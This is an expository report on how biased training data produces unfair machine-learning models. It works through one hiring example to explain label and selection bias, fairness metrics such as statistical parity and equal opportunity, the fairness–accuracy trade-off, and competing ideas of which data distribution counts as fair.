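# How training data makes machine learning unfair, and how the unfairness grows

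## How a model learns from data, and three meanings of bias

Machine learning builds software that works out a rule from past cases, called training data, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Training data is biased when it differs from data that would be fair to the groups of people in it, and a model that learns from biased data tends to repeat the bias in its decisions. Organisations now use machine-learning models to help make decisions in fields including lending, hiring, online advertising, pretrial detention, screening for child maltreatment and eligibility for welfare (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*).

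Organisations have reasons to prefer models to human judgement. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, cite a 2002 study of mortgage lending in which automated assessment was more accurate and produced smaller racial disparities. But *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) points out that a biased algorithm can do harm on a far larger scale than a prejudiced recruiter, because it can process thousands of résumés almost at once while the recruiter can judge a few dozen a day.

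### Examples, features and labels

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning in decisions about people, starts from a collection of past cases, called examples. Each example has features, which are the recorded facts about the case, and a label, which is the answer the model has to predict. For a job applicant, the features might be years of experience, degree subject and a test score, and the label might be whether the person is suitable for the job. Fairness is assessed by comparing how people fare according to a sensitive attribute, a trait such as sex or race, which may or may not be among the features.

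Take 1,000 job applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and suppose that half of each group is suitable.

| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Group B | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 turns the table into a distribution, which lists the possible combinations and the probability of each. An applicant picked at random is a suitable member of group A with probability 0.3 and a suitable member of group B with probability 0.2. A full distribution would also cover the features. We define this distribution as the fair one for the example, though in real cases people disagree about what the fair figures would be. In formulas, *Y* is the label (1 for suitable, 0 for not) and *A* is the sensitive attribute, whose two values here are group A and group B.

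An employer sees only a sample, a limited number of cases that reached its files by some process, rather than the whole distribution. If every applicant has the same chance of entering the files, the proportions in a large sample will be close to those in the table, and a sample of 100 applicants should include about 30 suitable members of group A. If the process favours some applicants, the sample comes from a different distribution, and collecting more cases by the same process gives a more exact picture of that distribution, not of the one in the table.

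### How training works

A model is a function that takes in features and returns a prediction. Google's *Supervised Learning* describes it as a collection of numbers that define the relationship between features and labels. To set those numbers, the training procedure computes a prediction for each example, compares it with the label, and converts the difference into a penalty called the loss. It then changes the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. A common loss is the squared difference. If the model predicts 0.8 for an applicant whose label is 1, the loss is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

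Ideally, training would minimise the average loss over every case the model could be applied to. Since the distribution of those cases is unknown, training minimises the average loss over the training sample, a method called empirical risk minimisation. A lecture from the University of Würzburg calls the sample average a good proxy if the sample is large enough, but this holds only for the distribution the sample came from.

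Developers usually hold back some of the examples to check the finished model. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe a loan-approval system with 1,000 examples, of which 600 are used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for the final test. The test shows whether the model works on new cases. It cannot reveal a distortion that all 1,000 examples share, because the test labels have the same distortion as the training labels.

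### Why the model reflects the data

A small calculation shows what minimising the loss does. Suppose a model has no information about applicants except their group, so that it must give one number, *c*, to everyone in group B. If a share *q* of the labels in group B are positive, the average squared loss for the group is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*².

The derivative with respect to *c* is 2(*c* − *q*), which is zero when *c* equals *q*, so the best prediction by this measure is the share of positive labels in the data. For the fair table that is 0.5. Now suppose the firm's records mark only 120 of the 400 members of group B as suitable. The best prediction becomes 0.3, which has an average loss of 0.21, while the fair answer of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. Training therefore moves the model away from the fair answer, and the developers see the error fall.

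The same principle applies to real models, which have many features and give different predictions to different applicants. The loss measures only the distance between predictions and recorded labels, not fairness. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) remark in *Bias in Machine Learning* that turning down applicants with very low incomes is technically the same operation as turning down applicants of one ethnicity. Society accepts the first and condemns the second, but that judgement is not in the data. Similarly, a dataset might show that smoking goes with cancer and that girls like pink while boys like blue. Barocas and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm has no general way to tell that the first pattern is knowledge and the second a stereotype.

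Machine translation was an early example. Turkish has gender-neutral pronouns, so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a nurse or an engineer into English must supply "he" or "she". Researchers tried this with dozens of occupations. According to Barocas and colleagues, the share of women in the occupation, together with the habit in written English of using "he" when the sex is unknown, predicted the program's choice almost perfectly.

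Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is not enough to prevent this, because other features can reveal it. For instance, the age at which a person began to program correlates with gender and is also relevant to how well they program. Developers can instead add a fairness requirement to the training procedure. Hellström and colleagues formulate one as a constraint that limits training to functions with equal error rates in both groups. Developers have to choose such a requirement themselves, and one based on error rates still relies on the recorded labels to determine what counts as an error.

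### Statistical, inductive and social bias

The word "bias" has several technical senses, some of which have nothing to do with unfairness. Hoiem's university lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML* lists five in current use, and this report uses three of them.

**Statistical bias** is a persistent error in one direction, which makes the average of an estimate differ from the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop whose estimated delivery times are always a few hours too early. Random errors cancel out over many deliveries, but this error does not. It does not necessarily put any group of customers at a disadvantage.

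**Inductive bias** is a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others. Every learner needs one because infinitely many functions match any set of examples perfectly, and most of them merely memorise the examples and fail on new cases. The designer must narrow the choice, for instance by allowing only straight lines or by favouring simple rules over complicated ones. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell named this preference "bias" in a 1980 paper. More data cannot fix a poor choice of inductive bias. In an example from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a model that can only draw straight lines will never fit the curve *y* = *x*² well. Inductive bias thus affects statistical bias. *How to Shift Bias* finds that, for a simple learner, a strong preference for the correct answer minimises statistical bias, while an equally strong preference for a wrong answer maximises it.

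**Social bias** is systematic unfair treatment of a person or group. The *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines it as disproportionate weight for or against one group compared with another, usually in a way people consider unfair, and ties the unfairness to protected attributes such as gender, race and age. Journalists mean this kind of bias when they describe a system as sexist or racist. It is also the subject of this report, so from here on "bias" without an adjective means social bias.

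Social bias can exist without statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that crime could be measured perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias, but the crime rates would still reflect the conditions of the society that produced them, including how its laws define a crime. In the hiring example, a model might predict a prejudiced manager's ratings without error, and its rating of every applicant would then reflect the manager's prejudice.

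### Measuring how groups fare

Comparing a model's rates for two groups shows whether it treats them differently. Suppose a model screens the 1,000 applicants. It accepts 240 suitable and 30 unsuitable people from group A, and 120 suitable and 40 unsuitable people from group B.

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: suitable people among all applicants | 300 of 600 = 50% | 200 of 400 = 50% |
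| Acceptance rate: accepted people among all applicants | 270 of 600 = 45% | 160 of 400 = 40% |
| True positive rate: accepted people among the suitable | 240 of 300 = 80% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| False negative rate: rejected people among the suitable | 60 of 300 = 20% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate: accepted people among the unsuitable | 30 of 300 = 10% | 40 of 200 = 20% |

The base rate describes the applicants, and the other four rates describe what the model does with them.

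Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same acceptance rate in every group. The model misses it by five percentage points, and would meet it by accepting 180 members of group B instead of 160. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) state it as a requirement that the people who receive a decision have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that the two versions are equivalent. If both groups have the acceptance rate *q*, group A's share of the accepted is 600*q* / (600*q* + 400*q*), which is 60% whatever *q* is.

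Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so that people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it with the example of borrowers who would repay a loan. The model here misses this standard by 20 percentage points. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so equal opportunity also means equal false negative rates. It places no condition on false positives.

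The acceptance rates differ by only five points, although the rates among suitable people differ by 20, because the model also accepts unsuitable members of group B more often than unsuitable members of group A. Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity because it can hide such gaps. A firm could accept all 300 suitable members of group A and only the 200 unsuitable members of group B, and both acceptance rates would be 50%. Equal opportunity relies on the labels being right about who is suitable, so a model can satisfy it and still be unfair if the recorded labels are unfair. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels. When base rates are equal, as in the fair table, a model that makes no mistakes satisfies both measures. When they differ, it satisfies only equal opportunity, which is the source of much of the dispute over which measure to use.

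### From society to a decision

Unfairness can enter at any stage between the state of society and a decision about one person, and Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm along the way. Data can describe society accurately and still record unfairness (historical bias). The data collected may include too few cases from some groups (representation bias), and the chosen features and labels may be poor stand-ins for what matters, or less accurate for one group than for another (measurement bias). Developers may then fit a single model to groups that need different ones (aggregation bias), or make technical choices that widen the differences in how well the model performs across groups (learning bias). They may test it on data that do not represent the people it will serve (evaluation bias), and users may put it to a purpose it was not designed for (deployment bias). The resulting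 decisions change people's lives, and so change the society that the next round of data describes. The seven sources can overlap, and a single system may have several.

The remedy depends on the source of the problem, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two invented cases. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that her data include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more, and the model improves. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and the ratings that people gave the candidates. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the new examples have the same kind of ratings.

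## Bias as the gap between the training distribution and a fair one

The laboratory in Suresh and Guttag's example gained nothing from adding more women to its data, because the new ratings had the same fault as the old ones. Stating that fault exactly requires a description of what fair data would have looked like. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, write P(Y, X, A) for the probabilities with which label, features and group would occur together in a fair world. They write P_D(Y, X, A) for the probabilities that the dataset D actually comes from. On this account, data are biased when

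P_D(Y, X, A) ≠ P(Y, X, A).

A developer can estimate P_D by counting records, but usually nobody observes P. In the applicant example, P is the table in which half of each group is suitable.

Other researchers use the same idea under different names. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat the recorded decision as a faulty measurement of a hidden "desert decision", the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) aims to minimise prediction error on unbiased data, even though only biased data are available for training.

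### Splitting the gap into parts

The rules of probability split the joint distribution into three factors:

P(Y, X, A) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A).

The vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the share of each group, P(X | A) is the distribution of features within a group, and P(Y | X, A) is the probability of each label for people with the same features and group.

If only P(A) is wrong, the data contain too many or too few members of a group, but those present are typical of it. If P(X | A) is wrong, the data misrepresent what the group is like. This would happen if a firm found its group B applicants through a single badly funded college, or if its test measured their skills less accurately. If P(Y | X, A) is wrong, people with given features have a different chance of a positive label than they would in fair data, as happens when the labels come from a prejudiced manager's ratings.

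Sampling error, the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from, is a separate problem from bias. In a random sample of 400 people from a group in which half are suitable, the observed share typically differs from 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. With 40,000 records from a process that marks only 30% of group B as suitable, the sampling error is a fraction of a point, but the 20-point gap between 30% and 50% remains.

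The gap also differs from a mismatch between training and deployment, in which a model is used on different cases from those it was trained on. If the same prejudiced manager rates applicants before and after the model is deployed, the training and deployment data match, but both are biased. Conversely, a firm could train a model on fair data about junior posts and then use it for senior ones. The model's predictions might be poor even though its training data were fair.

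### What label bias and selection bias do to the probabilities

Favier and colleagues show mathematically how two common processes move P_D away from P. To illustrate their results, suppose the applicant table also includes a test score, that half of each group scores high, and that in the fair distribution 75% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers are suitable. Group B then has 150 suitable and 50 unsuitable high scorers, and 50 suitable and 150 unsuitable low scorers.

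**Label bias** means that the recorded label differs from the fair one in a way that depends on group. In the model of Favier and colleagues, each person's label has some chance of switching to the opposite one, and that chance depends only on the person's group and fair label. Let ν be the share of a group's positive labels that become negative, and μ the share of its negative labels that become positive. For members of the group with features *x*,

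P_D(Y=1 | *x*) = (1 − ν) P(Y=1 | *x*) + μ (1 − P(Y=1 | *x*)).

The recorded probability is therefore a linear function of the fair one. P(A) and P(X | A) do not change, since nobody enters or leaves the data and everyone keeps their features.

Suppose the firm records 80 of group B's 200 suitable applicants as unsuitable, regardless of their scores. Then ν is 0.4 and μ is 0, so the probability of being recorded as suitable falls to 60% of its fair value throughout group B. It falls from 75% to 45% for high scorers, from 25% to 15% for low scorers, and from 50% to 30% for the group as a whole.

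**Selection bias** means that a person's chance of being in the data depends on group, or on group and label together. Its effect is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. Bayes' theorem gives

odds in the data = δ × fair odds,

where δ is the chance that the data keep a positive case from the group, divided by the chance that they keep a negative one. The multiplier is the same for every combination of features within a group.

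Suppose that 100 of group B's suitable applicants are missing, again without regard to score, while all the unsuitable ones remain, so δ is one half. The odds for high scorers fall from 3 to 1.5, lowering the probability from 75% to 60%, and the odds for the whole group fall from 1 to one half, a rate of 33%. The other factors change too. Group B's share of the data falls from 40% to 33%, and the share of high scorers in the group falls from 50% to 42% because most of the missing people were high scorers.

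If selection depends on group alone, δ equals 1 and the odds stay the same. This happens when the data include only 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable members of group B, with the same mix of scores as before. The table compares the three distortions, none of which changes group A's records.

| Group B | Fair data | 80 relabelled | 100 missing | Group shrunk to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 40% | 40% | 33% | 6% |
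| High scorers in the group | 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| High scorers labelled suitable | 75% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Low scorers labelled suitable | 25% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| All members labelled suitable | 50% | 30% | 33% | 50% |

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that a single formula covers label bias and selection bias. It gives the recorded probability as one linear expression in the fair probability divided by another. In the cases they study, the formula also preserves order within each group, so an applicant who is more likely to be suitable than another still looks more likely in the biased data. Favier and colleagues note that correcting the scores therefore amounts to using a different cut-off for each group. In the relabelled data, a cut-off of 50% rejects all of group B. A cut-off of 30% for that group alone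 accepts exactly its high scorers, as a cut-off of 50% does on fair data.

The proofs assume that the bias depends on group and label but not on the other features. Favier and colleagues describe this as a mathematically necessary simplification. If the manager marked down only those members of group B who went to a particular school, some of them would rank below less suitable applicants from the same group, and no cut-off would correct the ranking.

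### Why the size of the gap does not measure unfairness

One possible measure of bias is the distance between the two distributions. Total variation distance, a standard measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities in the two tables. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

In the relabelled data, the probability of a suitable member of group B falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and that of an unsuitable one rises from 0.20 to 0.28, so the distance is (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08. With 100 applicants missing, the total falls to 900. Both cells for group A rise from 0.300 to 0.333 and group B's cells become 0.111 and 0.222, so the distance is 0.09. When group B shrinks to 40 people, the total is 640. Each cell for group A rises to 0.469 and each cell for group B falls to 0.031, so the distance is 0.34.

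The distortion with the largest distance is thus the only one that does not change the label rates. It can still harm group B, because a model can learn little from 40 people, but it does not lower the share of the group labelled suitable. Relabelling lowers that share the most, yet it produces the smallest distance.

Zhang, Ying and Miao use a different measure, the probability that the recorded decision differs from the deserved one. It is higher for the relabelled data (0.08) than for the data with the shrunken group (0), whereas total variation distance ranks them the other way round. But it is also 0 for the data with 100 missing applicants, because every remaining label is correct. Since each measure leaves out some information, a report is more informative if it states which factor has changed, for which group and in which direction.

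### Accuracy against recorded and fair labels

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels, so it depends on whose labels are used. On the relabelled data, we can compare a rule that accepts high scorers from both groups with one that accepts only high scorers from group A.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on fair labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept high scorers in both groups | 71% | 75% |
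| Accept high scorers in group A only | 73% | 65% |

Only 45% of group B's high scorers have a positive label in the records, so rejecting them all produces fewer errors against those records than accepting them all. Training for accuracy on the records therefore selects the rule that rejects everyone in group B. Accepting high scorers from both groups would lower accuracy on the records by two points but raise accuracy on the fair labels by ten.

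Many papers describe a fairness–accuracy trade-off, meaning that a fairer model has to be less accurate. The mathematical argument is that a fairness requirement rules out some models, and the best of those left cannot be more accurate than the best of them all. This is correct when a model is trained and evaluated on the same distribution, but it does not apply to accuracy on P when the model is trained on P_D. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper, Abrams and Na (2021) object to the trade-off framing as a modelling assumption. They argue that work on the trade-off also tends to assume that strict equality can stand in for fairness and that historical context is irrelevant.

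Ordinary testing does not reveal bias in the training data when the test labels share it. In a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the model's accuracy in predicting true creditworthiness fell steadily as the bias in recorded repayments grew, because the model had no information about that bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data, and that group's true positive rate changed markedly in every dataset it considered.

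Fairness measures that rely on labels have the same weakness. Calibration, for example, requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that 45% of the people who score 0.45 in any group have a positive label. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing equal calibration on label-biased data necessarily leaves groups miscalibrated against the true labels. A model calibrated on the relabelled data gives group B's high scorers a score of 0.45, although 75% of them are suitable.

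### Simulations in which the fair labels are known

Real datasets rarely include the fair labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, built datasets that did. They generated some from scratch, with features, a group, a fair label independent of group, and a second label to which they added a chosen amount of bias. They built others from COMPAS, records of defendants in one Florida county. They treated its labels, which record reoffending within two years, as fair, and then added bias to them.

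They compared six classifiers. Three were reference points: an ordinary model trained on the biased labels, the same model trained on the fair labels, and a random classifier. The other three were meant to achieve statistical parity. One used reweighing, which weights the training examples so that group and label become independent. Another added a penalty to the loss equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. The last used the same penalty but computed it on a separate set of unlabelled cases.

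When Wick and colleagues scored the models on biased labels, the fairer models were sometimes less accurate, as earlier studies had found. The fairer models were more accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the fair labels, and the difference grew as the label bias increased.

This depended on the groups having equal base rates. The base rates differ in the original COMPAS data, and the fairness requirement at first reduced accuracy there, even on the labels declared fair. It helped only once the added label bias was large. Wick and colleagues therefore leave it to the practitioner to judge whether the assumption suits a given case. The simulations show that the trade-off can disappear, but they can't show that it does in a particular real dataset.

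Favier and colleagues also point out that the ordinary model's accuracy on the biased labels first falls as label bias increases and then rises again. When the bias is extreme, group membership almost determines the recorded label, so the label is easy to predict. High measured accuracy may therefore come from very biased data.

The results were different when Wick and colleagues tested selection bias by holding label bias at 20% and making positive cases from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data. The ordinary model became unfair to that group, while the two fair models that relied on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Only the model with the unlabelled cases stayed close to parity, because those cases had not gone through the biased selection.

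Favier and colleagues explain the overcorrection, which the applicant example illustrates. Suppose a model correctly predicts 75% for high scorers and 25% for low scorers in both groups. On fair data, its average prediction is 50% for each group. In the data with 100 missing applicants, only 125 of group B's 300 members are high scorers, so its average prediction for the group is about 46%. The correct model therefore fails the parity test on these data, and training that forces the difference between the groups' averages to zero has to move away from that model. Label bias doesn't cause this problem because it leaves the features unchanged, so a model's parity is the same on biased and fair data.

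### When a fairness requirement recovers the right model

In some cases a fairness requirement removes the effect of biased data completely. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) assume that the best rule for each group accepts the same share of people and disagrees, at random, with the same share η of true labels. Some members of group B are then missing from the training data or mislabeled. They prove that, within certain limits, if only rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data are considered, the one with the fewest errors on that data is the best rule for the true distribution. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

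The relabelled applicants show why this works. The correct rule, which accepts high scorers from both groups, has a true positive rate of 75% in each group even on the records, since it accepts 225 of 300 labelled positives in group A and 90 of 120 in group B. Mislabelling did not change this rate because it removed the same fraction of positives among high and low scorers. The rule that excludes group B has rates of 75% and 0%, which equal opportunity forbids. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, which produces 420 errors on the records, against 290 for the correct rule.

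The limits are there to make sure that the correct rule wins this comparison. When the only fault is label bias, the condition is

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where *r* is group B's share of the population and ν the share of its positive labels that become negative. With *r* = 0.4, η = 0.25 and ν = 0.4 the left side is 0.26, so the correct rule wins. A large group A with reliable labels helps. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, recovery works for any degree of mislabelling short of total, even in combination with missing cases. Sharma and Deshpande show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to arbitrary distributions, provided that the best available classifier is fair and robust and the bias stays within certain limits.

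Other fairness requirements recover the correct rule in fewer cases. Equalized odds, which demands equal false positive and true positive rates, fails under label bias because mislabelled people whom the correct rule accepts are counted as false positives. On the relabelled records, the correct rule has a false positive rate of 25% in group A and 39% in group B, so it violates equalized odds. When 100 applicants are missing, the correct rule accepts 50% of group A and only 42% of group B, so it violates statistical parity. Ordinary training would have made the right decisions in this case, since 60% of group B's high scorers still have a positive label, and imposing statistical parity introduces an error.

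The proof also requires equal base rates across groups. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, though they cite evidence that some crimes occur at similar rates in groups with very different arrest rates.

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study the case in which the groups appear in the wrong proportions in the training data, but a model's average loss within each group is the same as in the target population. The shrunken group B is an example. They find that requiring the same average loss in both groups helps for some target populations but not others.

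Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, while the fair model has 16% for both. If the majority makes up 60% of the target population, the ordinary model's overall error rate is 18%, which is worse than the fair model's. If the majority makes up 80%, the ordinary model's rate is 14%, which is better. The two models have equal error rates when the majority's share is (30 − 16) / (30 − 10), or 70%. Requiring fairness is therefore most likely to reduce overall accuracy when the training data understate the minority only slightly. For requirements such as equalized odds, Maity and colleagues construct a case in which enforcing fairness reduces accuracy even though the best model for the target population is itself fair. They also give an exact condition under which enforcing fairness recovers that best model. The condition holds, for instance,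 if the best model is fair and the biased data have the right overall share of each label but the wrong mix of groups within each label.

They tested the theory on COMPAS, with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained the models on the unaltered data and tested them on a set with equal numbers from each group, to represent the target population.

| Accuracy | Balanced test set | Test set like the training data |
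|---|---|---|
| Model with fairness requirement | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Model without it | 63.4% | 66.8% |

The ranking reverses when the test set changes, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small, and the reported variation is about one percentage point either way. The balanced test set also corrects only the group shares, so any errors in the recorded labels remain.

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at a symposium of the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a more recent approach that aims directly at the unobserved distribution. Liou assumes that cases come from an ideal distribution and that group-dependent noise then corrupts their labels. Since the amount of noise is unknown, the method is minimax, meaning it looks for the model with the best worst-case result. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the biased data minus a correction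 given by a formula, so it requires no fair labels. In experiments on partly synthetic data, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution. These results support the method where labels go wrong in the way Liou assumes, but it does not account for people missing from the data.

### Whether an ideal distribution can justify any classifier

A critic could object that the definition is too permissive, because if accuracy on the records does not count, a developer can defend any classifier by describing a world in which it would be accurate. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives a concrete basis for this concern by proving that ideal distributions always exist for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate one. The paper traces the trade-off to features that separate positive from negative cases less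 well in the disadvantaged group. The best classifier for each group then makes more errors in the disadvantaged group, and equalising the errors reduces accuracy.

The paper's example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, suitable people average 4 and unsuitable people average 0, so the best cut-off is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 4 and 1, so the best cut-off is 2.5 (the paper prints 1.5, but the midpoint of 1 and 4 is 2.5). These cut-offs reject 2.3% of suitable people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes the rejection rates equal but admits more unsuitable people, so accuracy in the disadvantaged group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. In the ideal distribution, unsuitable members of the disadvantaged group average 0 instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then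 best for both groups, and accuracy is 97.7%.

The theorem assumes that the labels are correct, that each group has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, that data are unlimited, and that in the ideal world positive and negative cases are as easy to tell apart in both groups as they are now in the advantaged group. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that even under these assumptions, more than one distribution would count as ideal. In the example, the only difference between the ideal world and the real one is that unsuitable people from the disadvantaged group do worse in the exam. The mathematics gives no reason to think that fairness would have produced that result.

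The objection also has a simpler form. For any classifier, we can keep the real applicants and define each one's ideal label as the classifier's prediction. The classifier is then perfectly accurate on this ideal distribution, even if it rejects everyone in group B. The existence of such a distribution is therefore no evidence that a classifier is fair.

Requiring the ideal distribution to satisfy a fairness condition excludes that classifier, but not every bad one. Zhang, Ying and Miao observe that deciding by coin flip is independent of group but does not give people what they deserve. Wick and colleagues use the same fact to argue that their result is not circular. Because a random classifier is also fair, assuming that the truth is fair does not determine whether a fairer model will be more accurate.

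Dutta and colleagues suggest choosing the ideal distribution closest to the observed one. This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the bias is as small as it could be, so it would correct heavily biased data too little.

A better defence is to choose P, and the process that distorted it, before looking at any classifier. This choice can conflict with the data. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women that records each person's degree and whether they received a positive label.

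| Share with a positive label | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
| Women | 0% | 50% | 67% | 27% |

In this model, label bias cannot account for the whole difference between men's and women's base rates if the proportions are exact and most labels are right. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with a bachelor's degree has a negative one, so no man's label has changed and the fair rate for men is 71%. Among women with doctorates, 67% have a positive label, so label bias can have turned at most a third of women's positive labels negative, and the fair rate for women is at most 41%.

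The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree level, so the same data do fit a different claim, that men and women with the same degree deserve the same chance and that a third of the women's positive labels were changed to negative.

The test is less useful for selection bias. Favier and colleagues prove that some pattern of missing people can always reconcile the observed data with equal base rates, so the dataset alone can never rule out selection bias as the explanation. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as a count of everyone who applied.

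## Which distribution counts as fair

So far we have assumed a fair distribution P for the 1,000 applicants in which half of each group is suitable. A real employer doesn't have this information. Its records mark 300 of the 600 people in group A as suitable (50%) and 120 of the 400 in group B (30%). To call those records biased, someone must first decide what the figures should be. At least four distributions could count as fair, and whether the records are biased depends on which one is chosen.

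### Four candidates for one dataset

The simplest option is to treat the population's actual distribution as fair. Data are then biased only where they differ from what an accurate and complete count would give. If 30% of group B really is suitable, the employer's records are fair, whatever caused the difference between the groups. Dutta and colleagues take this view of labels but not of features, because they think historic differences in opportunity have distorted the features.

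Under equal shares, every group has the same rate of positive labels. Wick and colleagues built this into their simulated data, and Blum and Stangl assume it in their proof. But the common rate still has to be chosen. If group A's rate of 50% is right for everyone, 80 people in group B were wrongly labeled negative. If the overall rate of 42% is right, 48 people in group B were wrongly labeled negative and 48 in group A were wrongly labeled positive.

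Another candidate is the distribution that would exist without past injustice. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a college that wants admissions to act as a social equaliser, and so judges applicants as they would have been if their class backgrounds had been equal. For the employer, this could change more than the labels, because with better schools more of group B might score high on the test and more might apply. No record contains these numbers, so anyone who uses this distribution has to estimate them from a theory of what the injustice did.

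The last candidate is what the law requires. US law restricts disparate impact, which occurs when a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) describe a common guideline for detecting it called the four-fifths rule, which checks whether one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at least four fifths of another's. If the employer hired everyone marked suitable, it would fail this test because group B's hiring rate would be only 60% of group A's. To pass, the employer would have to hire at least 40% of group B, or 160 people. The law allows exceptions, such as when business necessity justifies the difference. Favier and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the legal definition of discrimination has no strict mathematical form. The law therefore rules out some outcomes but doesn't define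 a single fair distribution.

| Candidate | Group A suitable | Group B suitable | Fault in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population as it is, if the count is right | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | None |
| Equal shares at group A's rate | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 80 labels in group B |
| Equal shares at the overall rate | 252 (42%) | 168 (42%) | 48 labels in each group |
| No past injustice | Unknown | Unknown | Labels, features and perhaps who applied |
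| Four-fifths rule | 300 (50%) | At least 160 (40%) | At least 40 too few positives in group B |

### Three spaces and two worldviews

Friedler and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about fairness to a confusion between what a decision-maker wants to know and what the records contain. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space holds the qualities that should determine the decision, such as an applicant's grit. The observed space holds the measurements, such as a score from a survey about grit. The decision space holds the outcomes, such as admission or rejection. An algorithm maps the observed space to the decision space, but people judge its fairness by how it treats differences in the construct space, which nobody can observe.

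Each space has a distance between its points, so that "similar people should receive similar treatment" becomes an exact statement. A decision rule *f* is fair if, for any two people *x* and *y*,

*d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε implies *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ ε′,

where the distance on the left is between the people in the construct space, the distance on the right is between their outcomes, and ε and ε′ are small tolerances. To check this, a decision-maker must assume something about the construct space, and Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

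Under "what you see is what you get", the distance between two people in the records is almost the same as the true distance between them, so a rule that treats similar records similarly also treats similar people similarly. But a yes-or-no rule must have a cut-off somewhere, and two almost identical people on either side of it get opposite answers.

Under "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, so a gap between them in the records comes from the measurement. Suppose two groups have the same average ability, but a test takes ten points off everyone in one of them. The scores still compare people correctly within each group, but comparisons between the groups are off by ten points. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for measurement that distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They prove that if the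 groups really are equal, a rule that gives both the same distribution of outcomes does not discriminate. If they are not equal, the same rule discriminates against the group that is better at the task, because it gives members of that group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group.

"We're all equal" can be a factual claim that the groups do not differ, or a moral claim that a decision-maker should ignore any difference because its causes, such as the local school, were outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. The distinction still matters because evidence of a real difference would refute only the factual claim.

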